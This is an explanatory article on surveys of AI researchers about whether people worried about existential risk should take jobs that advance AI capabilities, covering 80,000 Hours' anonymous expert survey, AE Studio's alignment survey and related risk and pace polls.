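# Surveys of AI researchers on whether to take jobs that advance AI capabilities

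## What the surveys ask, and the terms they use

Some engineers with the skills to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also believe that it carries an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its future. People who share this worry disagree about whether such an engineer should accept a job at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A few surveys have put that question to specialists. Many more have asked related questions, such as how fast AI should advance or how likely a catastrophe is, and readers can easily mistake answers to those for answers about taking the job.

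The case against taking these jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is that the great majority of them speed up the arrival of very powerful systems, which leaves everyone less time to learn how to make such systems safe. Researchers and engineers contribute directly, and sales staff and fundraisers indirectly. But the companies also have the strongest models and the most computing power, which safety researchers need too. A job there teaches skills that are hard to get elsewhere and may give an employee some influence over what the company does. The guide concludes that "it's complicated". It advises readers to avoid jobs that mainly speed AI up unless they have great trust in the company's leadership, and it acknowledges that some people think such work is never acceptable while nobody has a plan to make the result safe.

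Researchers still face the choice after they are hired. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the resignation drew wide attention to AI safety.

### Capabilities research, safety research and the border between them

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems better at tasks, whether by training larger models on more data (scaling), designing better architectures, or getting more out of the same computing power. A capabilities role is a job that advances AI capabilities, whether or not that is its stated aim. Safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems could do. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue what their developers intend.

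A single project can thus be both capabilities research, which is defined by its effect, and safety research, which is defined by its purpose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) also defined safety research by purpose, describing it to respondents as research that aims primarily to minimise the risks of AI rather than to improve its capabilities. The definition excluded any reduction in risk that comes simply from making systems more capable. Its examples included policy research and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified). Other people use the term more narrowly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a common conception in which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

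Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, shows how much trouble the border can cause. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word of text from the internet, and that is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a project of OpenAI's alignment team, tried to close the gap in three steps:

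1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The researchers used the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

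The new model followed explicit instructions more reliably than GPT-3, and on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up about half as often (21% against 41%). It was also more useful to customers, whose prompts supplied most of the material. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on several standard language tests, but the researchers found a way to recover most of the loss.

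RLHF work could count as either alignment or capabilities research. 80,000 Hours notes that people widely regard RLHF as an alignment technique, but that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution, and that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. One reader replied that RLHF accounted for most of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose success prompted Google and Microsoft to race. Christiano and this reader disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI, and calling the work "alignment" or "capabilities" doesn't settle that.

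*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the results of safety tests track general capability. The researchers used dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of ability to calculate a single capability score for each model, then correlated it with the models' safety results. MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability, while tests of ability correlate with one another at only 67.5% on average. A better score on this kind of alignment test may therefore reflect little more than a more capable model. However, the correlation compares finished models, so it can't show what any particular research project contributed. To assess that, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had proposed that researchers measure both how much a new method improves a safety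 score and whether it also improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images.

Ren and colleagues would limit the term "safety research" to goals on which progress can be measured separately from general capability. RLHF easily counts as safety research if the term is defined by the purpose of the work, but it fits their definition rather poorly. Two respondents who both report doing "safety research" may therefore mean quite different work.

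### Five questions that are easy to confuse

1. May I take this job? This is the acceptability question. The answer can vary with the team, the company and the applicant's other options.
2. Is capabilities research harmful on balance? This is about the net effect of a whole kind of work, whoever does it.
3. May researchers do safety research if it also advances capabilities? This is the question of overlap, and RLHF is a standard case.
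4. Should AI progress slow down? This question of pace is about what companies and governments should do.
5. How likely is a catastrophe? This is a forecast of risk. It recommends nothing until someone adds a view about what to do.

An engineer could put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, think capabilities research does more harm than good, and support an international slowdown, yet still take a junior job working on the software a frontier company uses for training. She might reason that a slowdown works only if all the leading companies join, and that her refusal would bind none of them. She might also think that one more junior engineer hardly changes when anything dangerous arrives, and that two years in the job would teach her things she needs for the safety work she plans to do afterwards.

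She could be wrong about any of this. For example, she may never leave. If she reasons that the company would otherwise have hired someone else, 80,000 Hours replies that the offer itself is a reason to think she would do the work better than the next candidate. But her views are consistent, because her view on a slowdown is about what everyone should do together, while her view on the job is about the difference one person makes. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a survey on the acceptability question, held both views, wishing that the companies would slow down but still recommending some of their jobs.

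Respondents who want a slowdown may still differ on whether to take a capabilities job. Someone who thinks it wrong to contribute to a harmful enterprise, whatever good might come of it later, will refuse the job if she thinks capabilities research is harmful, while someone who weighs the consequences of each job separately may accept it. Unless a survey includes a question about this moral premise, readers cannot infer from a respondent's wish for a slowdown whether she would take such a job. Nor can they infer from her opposition to a slowdown that she would accept an offer, since she may turn down a company because she distrusts its managers.

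### Samples, response rates and wording

In a purposive sample, the surveyor picks people for their knowledge or their range of views. 80,000 Hours wrote to the 22 people it thought best informed about capabilities roles, knowing that they held a range of views, and 11 answered. A sample like this can show which positions informed people take and why, but not how common each position is, because the surveyor chose the mix.

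A convenience sample is made up of whoever responds to an open invitation. The company AE Studio recruited this way for its *survey for alignment researchers*, offering donations to alignment organisations as an incentive. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 respondents. People who answer an open call may be more interested in the subject, or less busy, than those who ignore it.

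*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much self-selection can affect a survey's results. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 50.5% on average. AI researchers had given 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. The two surveys also differed in wording, answer format and date, so self-selection probably accounts for only part of the gap.

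The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, sent invitations for its latest published survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 80,000 Hours survey had a response rate of 50%, but that does not make its 11 hand-picked experts representative of AI researchers. Surveys with an open invitation usually have no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

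A survey can also miss people by never inviting them, including researchers at frontier companies, who have already accepted the kind of job in dispute. Portfolio reports that these companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the surveyors think their researchers are probably under-represented.

A Likert item is a statement that respondents rate on a fixed scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The AE Studio survey included the statement "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". Answers in this format are easy to count, but "some probability" could mean 1% or 90%, and a respondent who would treat those cases differently still has to choose one point on the scale. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar scale to ask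 machine learning researchers how much priority AI safety should have compared with the present, with five answers from "much less" to "much more".

In a split-ballot experiment, surveyors randomly assign respondents different wordings of a question. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the wording. The difference is sometimes small. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes four versions of a question about extinction or a similar outcome, three of which had a median answer of 5% in 2023, while the fourth had a median of 10%. The difference can also be much larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two descriptions of human-level automation produced median dates about 69 years apart.

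### Which survey asked which question

The AI Impacts series is by far the largest body of evidence here. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with questions about what AI will do, when, and how good or bad the results may be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a smaller group about risk and compared safety researchers with academics and people in industry.

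The newest figures on pace come from the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping". The two figures are compatible if the rest of that majority chose to stop.

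| Survey | Who answered | Question, of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 11 of 22 chosen experts | Acceptability |
| Berg and colleagues, for AE Studio | About 125 alignment researchers | Overlap |
| AI Impacts | Published AI researchers: 352 (2016), 738 (2022), 2,778 (2023), 1,580 (2024) | Pace and risk |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Risk |
| Cybernews, as Playtech reports | 103 AI researchers | Pace and risk |

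The table has no row for whether capabilities research is harmful on balance, though several of the 80,000 Hours experts discuss this when answering the question about jobs. Zhang and colleagues and AI Impacts both asked about the priority of safety research. That item falls outside the five questions because a respondent can want more safety research without wanting less of anything else.

Two other kinds of evidence concern personal conduct. Some surveys include questions about which work researchers would refuse to do. These are acceptability questions even when the work isn't capabilities research. Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter in 2026, but it lists only people who agree with it, so it can't be used to calculate what percentage agree.

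## The 80,000 Hours survey: 11 experts on taking capabilities roles

80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and many of its readers want to reduce the risks of AI. It asked 22 people whether these readers should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities or avoid them. They could answer in prose at any length. Eleven replied, all anonymously, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full with minor edits for clarity. Expert 7 wrote one sentence, while Experts 3, 6 and 8 wrote several hundred words each.

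Free-text answers let readers see what would change each expert's advice. Anonymity probably made some experts franker, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether an expert works for a frontier AI company or owns shares in one. 80,000 Hours thinks the replies probably give a reasonable picture of the range of views in the wider group. Readers can't check this claim, which covers only the range of views.

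Nearly all the experts answered by weighing good consequences against bad ones. Only Expert 5 also explicitly appealed to moral duty.

The survey first appeared in October 2022. *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022), a digest of posts on two online forums, lists it among that week's posts. A Portuguese translation, Hilton (2022), in *Conselhos anônimos*, gives the same month and names Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours as the author. One online bibliography wrongly dates the survey to 2023. The digest mentions only ten replies, so the eleventh may have arrived after publication. At least ten of the experts therefore probably wrote their replies before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

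### Sorting the replies

80,000 Hours didn't count the replies for or against, so this section sorts them by what the expert advises if all they know about a job is that it would advance AI capabilities. A reply is "against by default" if the expert advises turning the job down unless some exception applies, and "generally favourable" if the expert advises being open to it unless some exception applies. It is "case by case" if the advice depends on further facts about the job or the applicant.

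| Expert | Sorted as | Advice in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generally favourable | Early-career technical jobs are usually worth it; fundraising and publicity usually aren't |
| 2 | Case by case | Pursue the parts of safety research that are tied to capabilities |
| 3 | Against by default | Don't advance capabilities; if you must, do it in private |
| 4 | Case by case | Yes for learning skills, with precautions; yes for lobbying from inside, if very senior |
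| 5 | Against by default | Join only a company that neither pushes the frontier nor publishes |
| 6 | Case by case | Avoid most work on the bottlenecks to AGI; worry less about the rest |
| 7 | Against by default | Be sceptical, though a big payoff can justify some research |
| 8 | Generally favourable | Spread out across machine learning if there are other good reasons to |
| 9 | Against by default | Work on alignment directly whenever possible |
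| 10 | Generally favourable | One engineer does little harm, and the benefits can easily outweigh it |
| 11 | Case by case | A job at a large company is fine for people who build trust between companies |

By this count, four replies are against, four say it depends on the case and three are favourable, but several could be classified differently. Expert 2 discusses only safety research that overlaps with capabilities research and gives no advice about ordinary capabilities jobs, so a strict reader might leave that reply out. Expert 4 would approve of taking a job to learn skills if the applicant takes certain precautions, and a reader who expects most applicants to take them could call this favourable. Expert 11 approves of some jobs at large companies, but tells people who can't judge their own social influence to stay out of all capabilities research. Expert 5 accepts some AI jobs, but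 hardly any at the companies in dispute.

If Experts 4 and 11 count as favourable, the totals become four against, two case by case and five favourable. If Experts 6 and 11 count as against, the totals become six against, two case by case and three favourable. The *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* counted ten replies and sorted them separately: two "mostly yes", four "it depends", three "mostly no" and one "strong no". Those totals match the table except for one missing favourable reply, although the digest doesn't list the experts in each category.

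The 11 people who didn't reply affect the result far more than these borderline cases. If none of them was against capabilities roles, the share against among all 22 would be 4/22, or 18%. If all of them were, it would be 15/22, or 68%. The favourable share could be anywhere from 14% to 64%. Those who didn't reply may differ from those who did, since employees of frontier companies may have preferred to avoid the subject, and people who found the answer obvious may not have bothered to write it down.

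### How much time a capabilities job costs

Expert 3 believes that humanity will probably destroy itself if it builds AGI well before learning how to give it the right goals. In this expert's view, capabilities research mainly brings that disaster closer, and any benefit from understanding the field better or influencing colleagues is tiny by comparison.

People who are less worried about speed often say that alignment researchers can't do much real work until they have more advanced systems to study. Expert 3 thinks this is partly true, and uses an example to show why it doesn't justify speeding up. Suppose that a problem in alignment takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one. Suppose also that humanity has 5 years after the invention of AGI before someone destroys everything. At constant rates, researchers get through 1/20 of the problem in each year before AGI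 and 1/10 in each year after it. If they work on it for *t* years before AGI, they finish in time only if

$$\frac{t}{20} + \frac{5}{10} \geq 1,$$

so *t* must be at least 10. They have to do half the work before AGI exists. If it arrives after 8 years, they will be 90% finished when time runs out.

The example only works for a problem that requires serial time, where each step has to wait for the one before. If researchers could divide the problem up, a bigger field could make up for the lost years. The example also depends on its numbers, which are only illustrative. If researchers with an AGI needed just 5 years, they could do all the work after it arrived, and an earlier arrival wouldn't hurt them on this problem.

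The 5 years might not be fixed either. In the example, a year of work after AGI is worth two years before it, so bringing AGI forward by one year would cause no net loss if it also lengthened the period afterwards by six months. Expert 6 describes how something similar could happen. If companies spend more on training large models now, they have less room for a sudden jump in spending when AGI is near. Progress could then be slower just before AGI, giving researchers more time with models that are nearly AGI. Expert 6 adds that much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, which limits the benefit.

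A related argument, known as the hardware overhang, is that if AI progress slows while the world keeps making chips, a later breakthrough could lead to very fast progress because a huge stock of chips would be available. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, objects that the stock wouldn't grow independently, since AI companies' orders push chip makers to produce more. 80,000 Hours still takes the argument seriously, but acknowledges that OpenAI's version is hard to reconcile with the large investments in computing power pursued by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

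Expert 4 lists another possible benefit of speed, which is that fewer developers would be competing to build AGI at the critical time. Expert 9 calls people who act on arguments like these "extremely irresponsible", but offers little against the arguments except that alignment is already behind. To judge the arguments, it would help to know whether faster progress today lengthens or shortens the period in which researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, but no expert gives evidence on this.

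### How much one person adds

Expert 8 accepts that capabilities research can do harm but doubts that one more researcher makes much difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the field by about 1/6,000. Companies already have billions of dollars in incentives to do this work. Expert 8 thinks a person who understands the risks does more good by learning about other parts of machine learning, perhaps leading a new area of safety research and influencing what colleagues consider normal. Expert 8 excludes large companies and funders from the argument because their decisions do significantly affect the field.

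By contrast, Expert 9 describes the field as small, with talent extremely concentrated and the top researchers and engineers each responsible for a lot of the total progress. If 100 of the 6,000 people made half of all progress, each of them would account for 1/200 of it, 30 times Expert 8's average. Each of the other 5,900 would account for about 1/11,800, roughly half that average.

The difference can decide whether a job is worth taking. An engineer might spend two years at a frontier AI company to learn skills for later safety research. If she speeds up the field by 1/6,000 during that time, AGI comes about three hours sooner, and every safety researcher loses those three hours. If there are 1,000 safety researchers (a round number for illustration), the total loss is about four months of one person's work, which she could plausibly make up. If she is one of the top 100, AGI comes about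 three and a half days sooner and the loss is ten years of one person's work, so her two years would have to make her a remarkably better safety researcher.

This rough calculation treats every researcher's time as equally useful and ignores any benefit from faster progress. It also ignores her effect on others. Expert 6 points out that impressive results can encourage others to spend more on training large models or to do more capabilities research, so a person's own share of the work may understate the acceleration they cause.

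An offer from a frontier company is some evidence that an applicant isn't average, though a junior engineer may be far from the top 100. Expert 10 agrees with Expert 8 that a single engineer or researcher usually has a small effect. 80,000 Hours quotes Expert 8's estimate in its career review and sees some merit in the argument, but is wary because people could use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts. It suggests that applicants first try hard to find another way to build the skills they need.

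### Why the label "capabilities" settles so little

Expert 6 thinks that "capabilities work brings AGI closer" is right on average but too simplified to be of much use. Expert 6 worries most about "AGI-bottleneck" work, which removes a plausible obstacle to AGI. The largest category of this work makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. It includes better architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), arithmetic that uses fewer digits, and better hardware.

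Most academic machine learning falls outside this category. So does much of the work that makes language models do what users want, because it makes them more useful without giving the underlying model a much better understanding of the world. Expert 6 gives different advice for different work:

- Avoid AGI-bottleneck work unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or comes with careful safeguards, even if it would help your career.
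- If a project aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck, talk to other people first. The usual answer will be to go ahead.
- Judge a project that has little to do with AGI, such as applying machine learning to a practical problem, mainly by its other effects.
- Students should choose the project that will teach them most, since most student projects don't end up mattering much.

This advice is much easier to use than a rule about all capabilities research, but someone still has to identify the bottlenecks. Expert 6 acknowledges that much AGI-bottleneck work may also help AI models assist with alignment research, and that even published work of this kind is only "probably" harmful.

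Expert 8 goes further and thinks the line between capabilities and safety is often too fuzzy to guide choices. By 2022, many people at the centre of AI safety considered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, a good bet, though they had paid little attention to it several years earlier. Expert 8 expects the same to happen with areas that people now regard as capabilities research. Expert 9 agrees that the two overlap but thinks that promising alignment research often advances capabilities, while capabilities research helps alignment only rarely and by accident. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2023 that "we" had a somewhat poor record of predicting which research would help safety. That slightly favours Expert 8's view, but it is also a reason to distrust anyone who says their own capabilities project will help safety.

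Even the experts who oppose capabilities roles by default don't judge a role only by whether it is labeled capabilities work. Expert 9 tells applicants to look at the team, because some companies with a bad reputation have teams that care about alignment, while some that talk a lot about safety have large teams working to speed up capabilities. Expert 3 would allow some capabilities advances that necessarily follow from progress on alignment.

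Several of the experts consider seniority, which can count for or against taking a role. Expert 1 thinks a junior engineer's gain in skill probably outweighs the harm she does, whereas a senior fundraiser could greatly speed up a company and learn little that is useful for safety. Expert 4 would support joining a company to lobby for safety only if the position is very senior. A senior person can do more harm and more good, so knowing the seniority of a role doesn't help an applicant much in deciding whether to take it unless she knows what she would use the position for.

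### Publishing, secrecy and trust between companies

Expert 5 thinks that nobody has a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world. They object most strongly to spreading advances to others, whether by publishing results, releasing models or source code, showing off exciting abilities, or making AI companies look so profitable that other people start their own. "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," they write. Expert 5 advises readers to find a company that doesn't push the frontier and, ideally, says clearly that its research will always stay closed. Expert 5 also advises checking that colleagues there won't mind giving up the prestige of publishing.

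Secrecy can stop one company's discovery from speeding up all the others, but it also keeps outside safety researchers from using the discovery. Expert 6 warns that restrictions on disclosure can break down and can reduce the benefits for alignment. Expert 3 doubts that companies will keep quiet when it matters. They may promise to become secretive later, but until then they publish enough for an attentive reader to work out their ideas, perhaps because they need publications to attract good staff.

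Secrecy also would not make the companies careful. Expert 3 argues that if several teams each believe they can recognise an unsafe system and hold it back, the outcome for everyone depends on the most mistaken team. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so an employee who judges the risk by her own team alone would underestimate it.

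Expert 11 thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically, can deal with each other and the public in good faith. They need enough trust to agree on rules and to stop many smaller companies from doing something rash. A capabilities job at a large company is therefore probably good if the employee increases that trust, which Expert 11 suggests measuring as a percentage. An employee contributes 1% if, without deceiving anyone, she causes one company to lower by 1% its estimate of the chance that another will betray it after building transformative AI first. A contribution of 0.1% might be too small to justify the job, and 10% is more than enough.

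It's hard to see how an engineer could measure this. Companies don't publish how likely they think a rival is to betray them, and a friendship with someone at the rival might change that estimate by 1% or not at all. Expert 11 tells people who can't make this judgment to stay out of capabilities research in any setting, which, taken literally, probably rules out most engineers. Expert 11 also says that an employee who has an idea that would bring AGI forward by six months should probably keep it from her employer. That may be wise, but it seems to conflict with starting a relationship based on good faith.

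### Changing values and influence from inside

A plan to learn at a frontier company and then move to safety research works only if the person still wants to move. Expert 1 says that people at these companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that motivated reasoning and social pressure contribute to this. Expert 4 wouldn't be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind for the skills, made friends there, came to admire the systems and ended up thinking the risk was overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

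Both warnings come from personal impressions. The phrase "have, or develop" allows for two explanations. The job may change people's views, or people who already think alignment is easy may be more willing to take it. Comparing employees with outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people before they join and again a few years later, especially if they also followed similar people who had turned down offers.

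Expert 4 opposes taking a capabilities job to learn skills unless the person keeps friends who worry about existential risk and keeps reading research on it. Expert 1 would like alignment researchers to spend part of their careers inside AI companies and part outside. Expert 10 generally favours these jobs but still tells employees to make sure they could afford to leave, and to keep asking themselves whether they would.

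80,000 Hours adds that colleagues can change someone's mind with good arguments, so a change of view isn't always a failure. But high pay makes the problem worse. Some employees told themselves they would leave when they should, then stayed longer, partly because they had a financial incentive to stay.

Several experts think an employee can also change the company. Expert 10 suggests spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest paying attention to what the company does and speaking up, since managers listen more to good performers. Expert 3 argues that if conscientious people all refused to work on capabilities until alignment was in better shape, their refusal would influence the field, and that each one who accepts a job weakens that influence. This argument is about what a group can do together, so an estimate of one person's effect, such as 1/6,000, doesn't answer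 it.

### From the replies to careers advice

80,000 Hours drew on the replies for a review of jobs at leading AI companies, published in June 2023. It concluded that advancing capabilities was overall "probably harmful", but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It advised readers to avoid work on more efficient training of very large models unless they felt very confident that the company was a force for good, and gave the same examples of such work as Expert 6: architectures, optimisers, reduced precision and hardware. Its warning about marketing and fundraising resembles Expert 1's.

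80,000 Hours was much less sure about the ethics. It asked whether a job that causes serious harm might be impermissible even if it does more good than harm, and found it "really unclear" how capabilities roles fitted into its general guidance. It guessed that it was right to recommend them sometimes, but said it could easily change its mind. It also did not recommend one company over another. Some people it had spoken to had strong opinions about which was best, but they disagreed with one another. When a reader asked for a firmer position, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view.

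80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the review because the past year's events had made it more concerned, according to its announcement of the new version on 30 August 2024. Several of these events involved OpenAI, whose board had tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023. In spring 2024, several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly because the company hadn't given them the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

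The revised review contains a rule of thumb against any work that has faster progress towards transformative AI as "a primary effect". 80,000 Hours calls the rule "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but doesn't treat it as decisive in every case. A job can have more than one primary effect, so a role that teaches an engineer a lot but also greatly speeds up AI would still break the rule, and she would have to justify it as an exception.

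80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up AI progress the most. It expects fine-tuning finished models and building applications to speed it up less, although good products bring in investment that can pay for larger models later.

It also rejects the claim that a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would take it. Besides the job offer, it points to high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the companies are short of talent, so one more skilled applicant means more work gets done. This effect must vary by job, since a refusal matters much less to a company with hundreds of nearly equal applicants than to one that has searched for months for a specialist. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. It adds that people who believe the work is harmful have a strong common-sense moral reason not to do it,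 even if someone else will.

The revised review relied on the survey with 11 replies and two follow-up surveys, only one of which the 2023 version mentions. 80,000 Hours links to a write-up of the first survey but gives no questions, number of respondents or results for either follow-up, so outsiders can't check how much the follow-ups contributed to the change in its advice.

The advice had barely changed by September 2026, and the review still named the leading companies "as of summer 2024". Later edits updated the names of government institutes and the account of OpenAI's legal dispute over its structure. In a footnote relevant to its advice about working at Anthropic, the review discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an article it recommends, cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president.

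### Two critics of the advice

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised the advice before it was revised, in a 2024 episode of 80,000 Hours' own podcast. He didn't object to people joining a company to do real safety research if they had checked that it wouldn't end up as capabilities research. But he found it indefensible to take a job at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain skills or influence while directly building the systems that cause the danger. He thought that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were pushing the frontier like this, and that anyone who needed experience could get it elsewhere.

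Mowshowitz's numbers affect Expert 8's estimate. If 1,000 people do the work that counts, the average share is 1/1,000, six times what Expert 8 assumed. The interviewer replied that 80,000 Hours considers the matter complicated. Its revised review is somewhat closer to Mowshowitz's view, as it now lists companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier among the places to learn machine learning. But it still allows exceptions, while Mowshowitz saw none for people who share his view of the risk.

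Ellen thinks that even safety research at these companies does more harm than good. He argues that safety techniques help the companies sell more capable products, that findings about dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas for building them, and that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. He adds that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. He also distrusted the 2022 survey, and in a May 2023 email he urged 80,000 Hours to reconsider relying on advice from researchers whom technology companies pay or fund. Because the experts are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them receive such money.

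The 80,000 Hours job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked", including some in engineering support and product development. Ellen objected that the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' risky behaviour, and he thought many would click through without reading the careful review. 80,000 Hours removed one post he had flagged, a software engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than the original listing had suggested.

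Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that it disagreed about safety research, and that even a non-safety role at one of these companies could be the best next step for some readers. A colleague said 80,000 Hours had since added links to its advice on working at an AI lab. By July 2024, another forum post had called for 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board entirely.

One reader of Ellen's post defended capabilities jobs on different grounds, arguing that if a worried engineer turns the job down, the company will hire someone about as skilled who cares less about the risk. The reader added that capabilities staff may see projects that the safety team never hears about, and that managers may find it harder to dismiss a warning from an engineer whose job isn't safety. This defence assumes that the company could easily replace the engineer's skill but not her concern about risk. If 80,000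 Hours is right that an offer usually goes to someone better than the next candidate, she also brings the company extra skill, and the defence holds only if her concern matters more than that skill.

Ellen answered that the decision shouldn't be treated as an individual one, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice and might start to restrict the work. He also said he knew of no researcher who had yet blown the whistle on an AGI company. The other reader thought it was too early for that, because current systems weren't yet dangerous enough for anyone to risk their career. A few months later, the senior safety staff resigned from OpenAI. In its revised review, 80,000 Hours says employees who see serious harm can resign, complain internally or blow the whistle, but that resigning probably won't make a difference in many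 cases.

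## The AE Studio survey: 125 alignment researchers on capabilities and alignment work

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment research agenda, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on whether people should do alignment research that might also make AI systems more capable. This group was larger than the group of experts 80,000 Hours asked about jobs, and the question was narrower. Most of the researchers had no objection in principle but expected their colleagues to object.

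### How the survey worked

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on two parallel surveys. About 250 people active in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, answered one. The alignment researchers answered the other, which included the questions about capabilities.

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. The posts linked to an online form that took about 15 minutes. The company gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent whose alignment research was being funded by a grant at the time. The donations came to $3,720, so 93 people qualified. AE Studio stopped donating for responses that came in after 9 March 2024, but Berg, the lead author, kept the form open while the analysis continued, so some later respondents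 may have qualified without triggering a donation.

After questions about their background, personality and moral values, respondents rated statements about alignment on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave their own view first. Later they rated the same statements again, this time saying whether "the alignment research community as a whole" believed them. Two of the statements were about capabilities:

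- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed with the first statement and about 65% with the second, according to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a follow-up post from September 2024. The rest either agreed or chose the midpoint, so at most about 30% thought that people shouldn't do this mixed kind of research. AE Studio charted the full distributions but didn't give the exact split in the text. It also released the anonymised answers, along with the code for a tool for filtering them, in a public repository, the *alignment survey dashboard*.

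### What a respondent who disagreed was rejecting

Neither statement mentions a job. Respondents who disagreed with the first were rejecting a ban on every alignment project that has any chance of advancing capabilities. Such a ban would cover many projects. For example, a researcher who discovers why a model makes arithmetic mistakes might give someone else an idea for fixing them.

Someone can reject that ban and still oppose capabilities jobs. *Request*, an online post, takes a position close to this. It asks people to stop pushing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose", but says it isn't asking anyone to avoid every action that might advance it, because a lot of alignment research may be entangled with capabilities research.

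People who agreed with the ban consider even alignment research unacceptable when it might advance capabilities, so they must consider a job that mainly advances capabilities worse. The first item can therefore identify the strictest opponents of capabilities work, who make up at most 30% of the sample. But we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the other 70% would accept such a job, and they might all turn it down.

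The second statement has a different problem, because "mutually exclusive" could apply to a person, a project or the whole field. An engineer thinking of her own time might agree, since she can't spend the same week on both new architectures and alignment. If she is thinking of a single project, she might disagree, since a method like RLHF can serve both goals. She might also disagree if she has the whole field in mind, since it does both kinds of work. Two respondents told AE Studio that they found the capabilities questions unclear, and the company accepts that this may have added noise to the results. Others may also have been puzzled but picked an answer anyway.

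### The prediction gap

Respondents expected the community to see capabilities and alignment work as fundamentally incompatible, but their own answers leaned fairly strongly against that view. This is a prediction gap, a difference between what a group believes and what its members think it believes.

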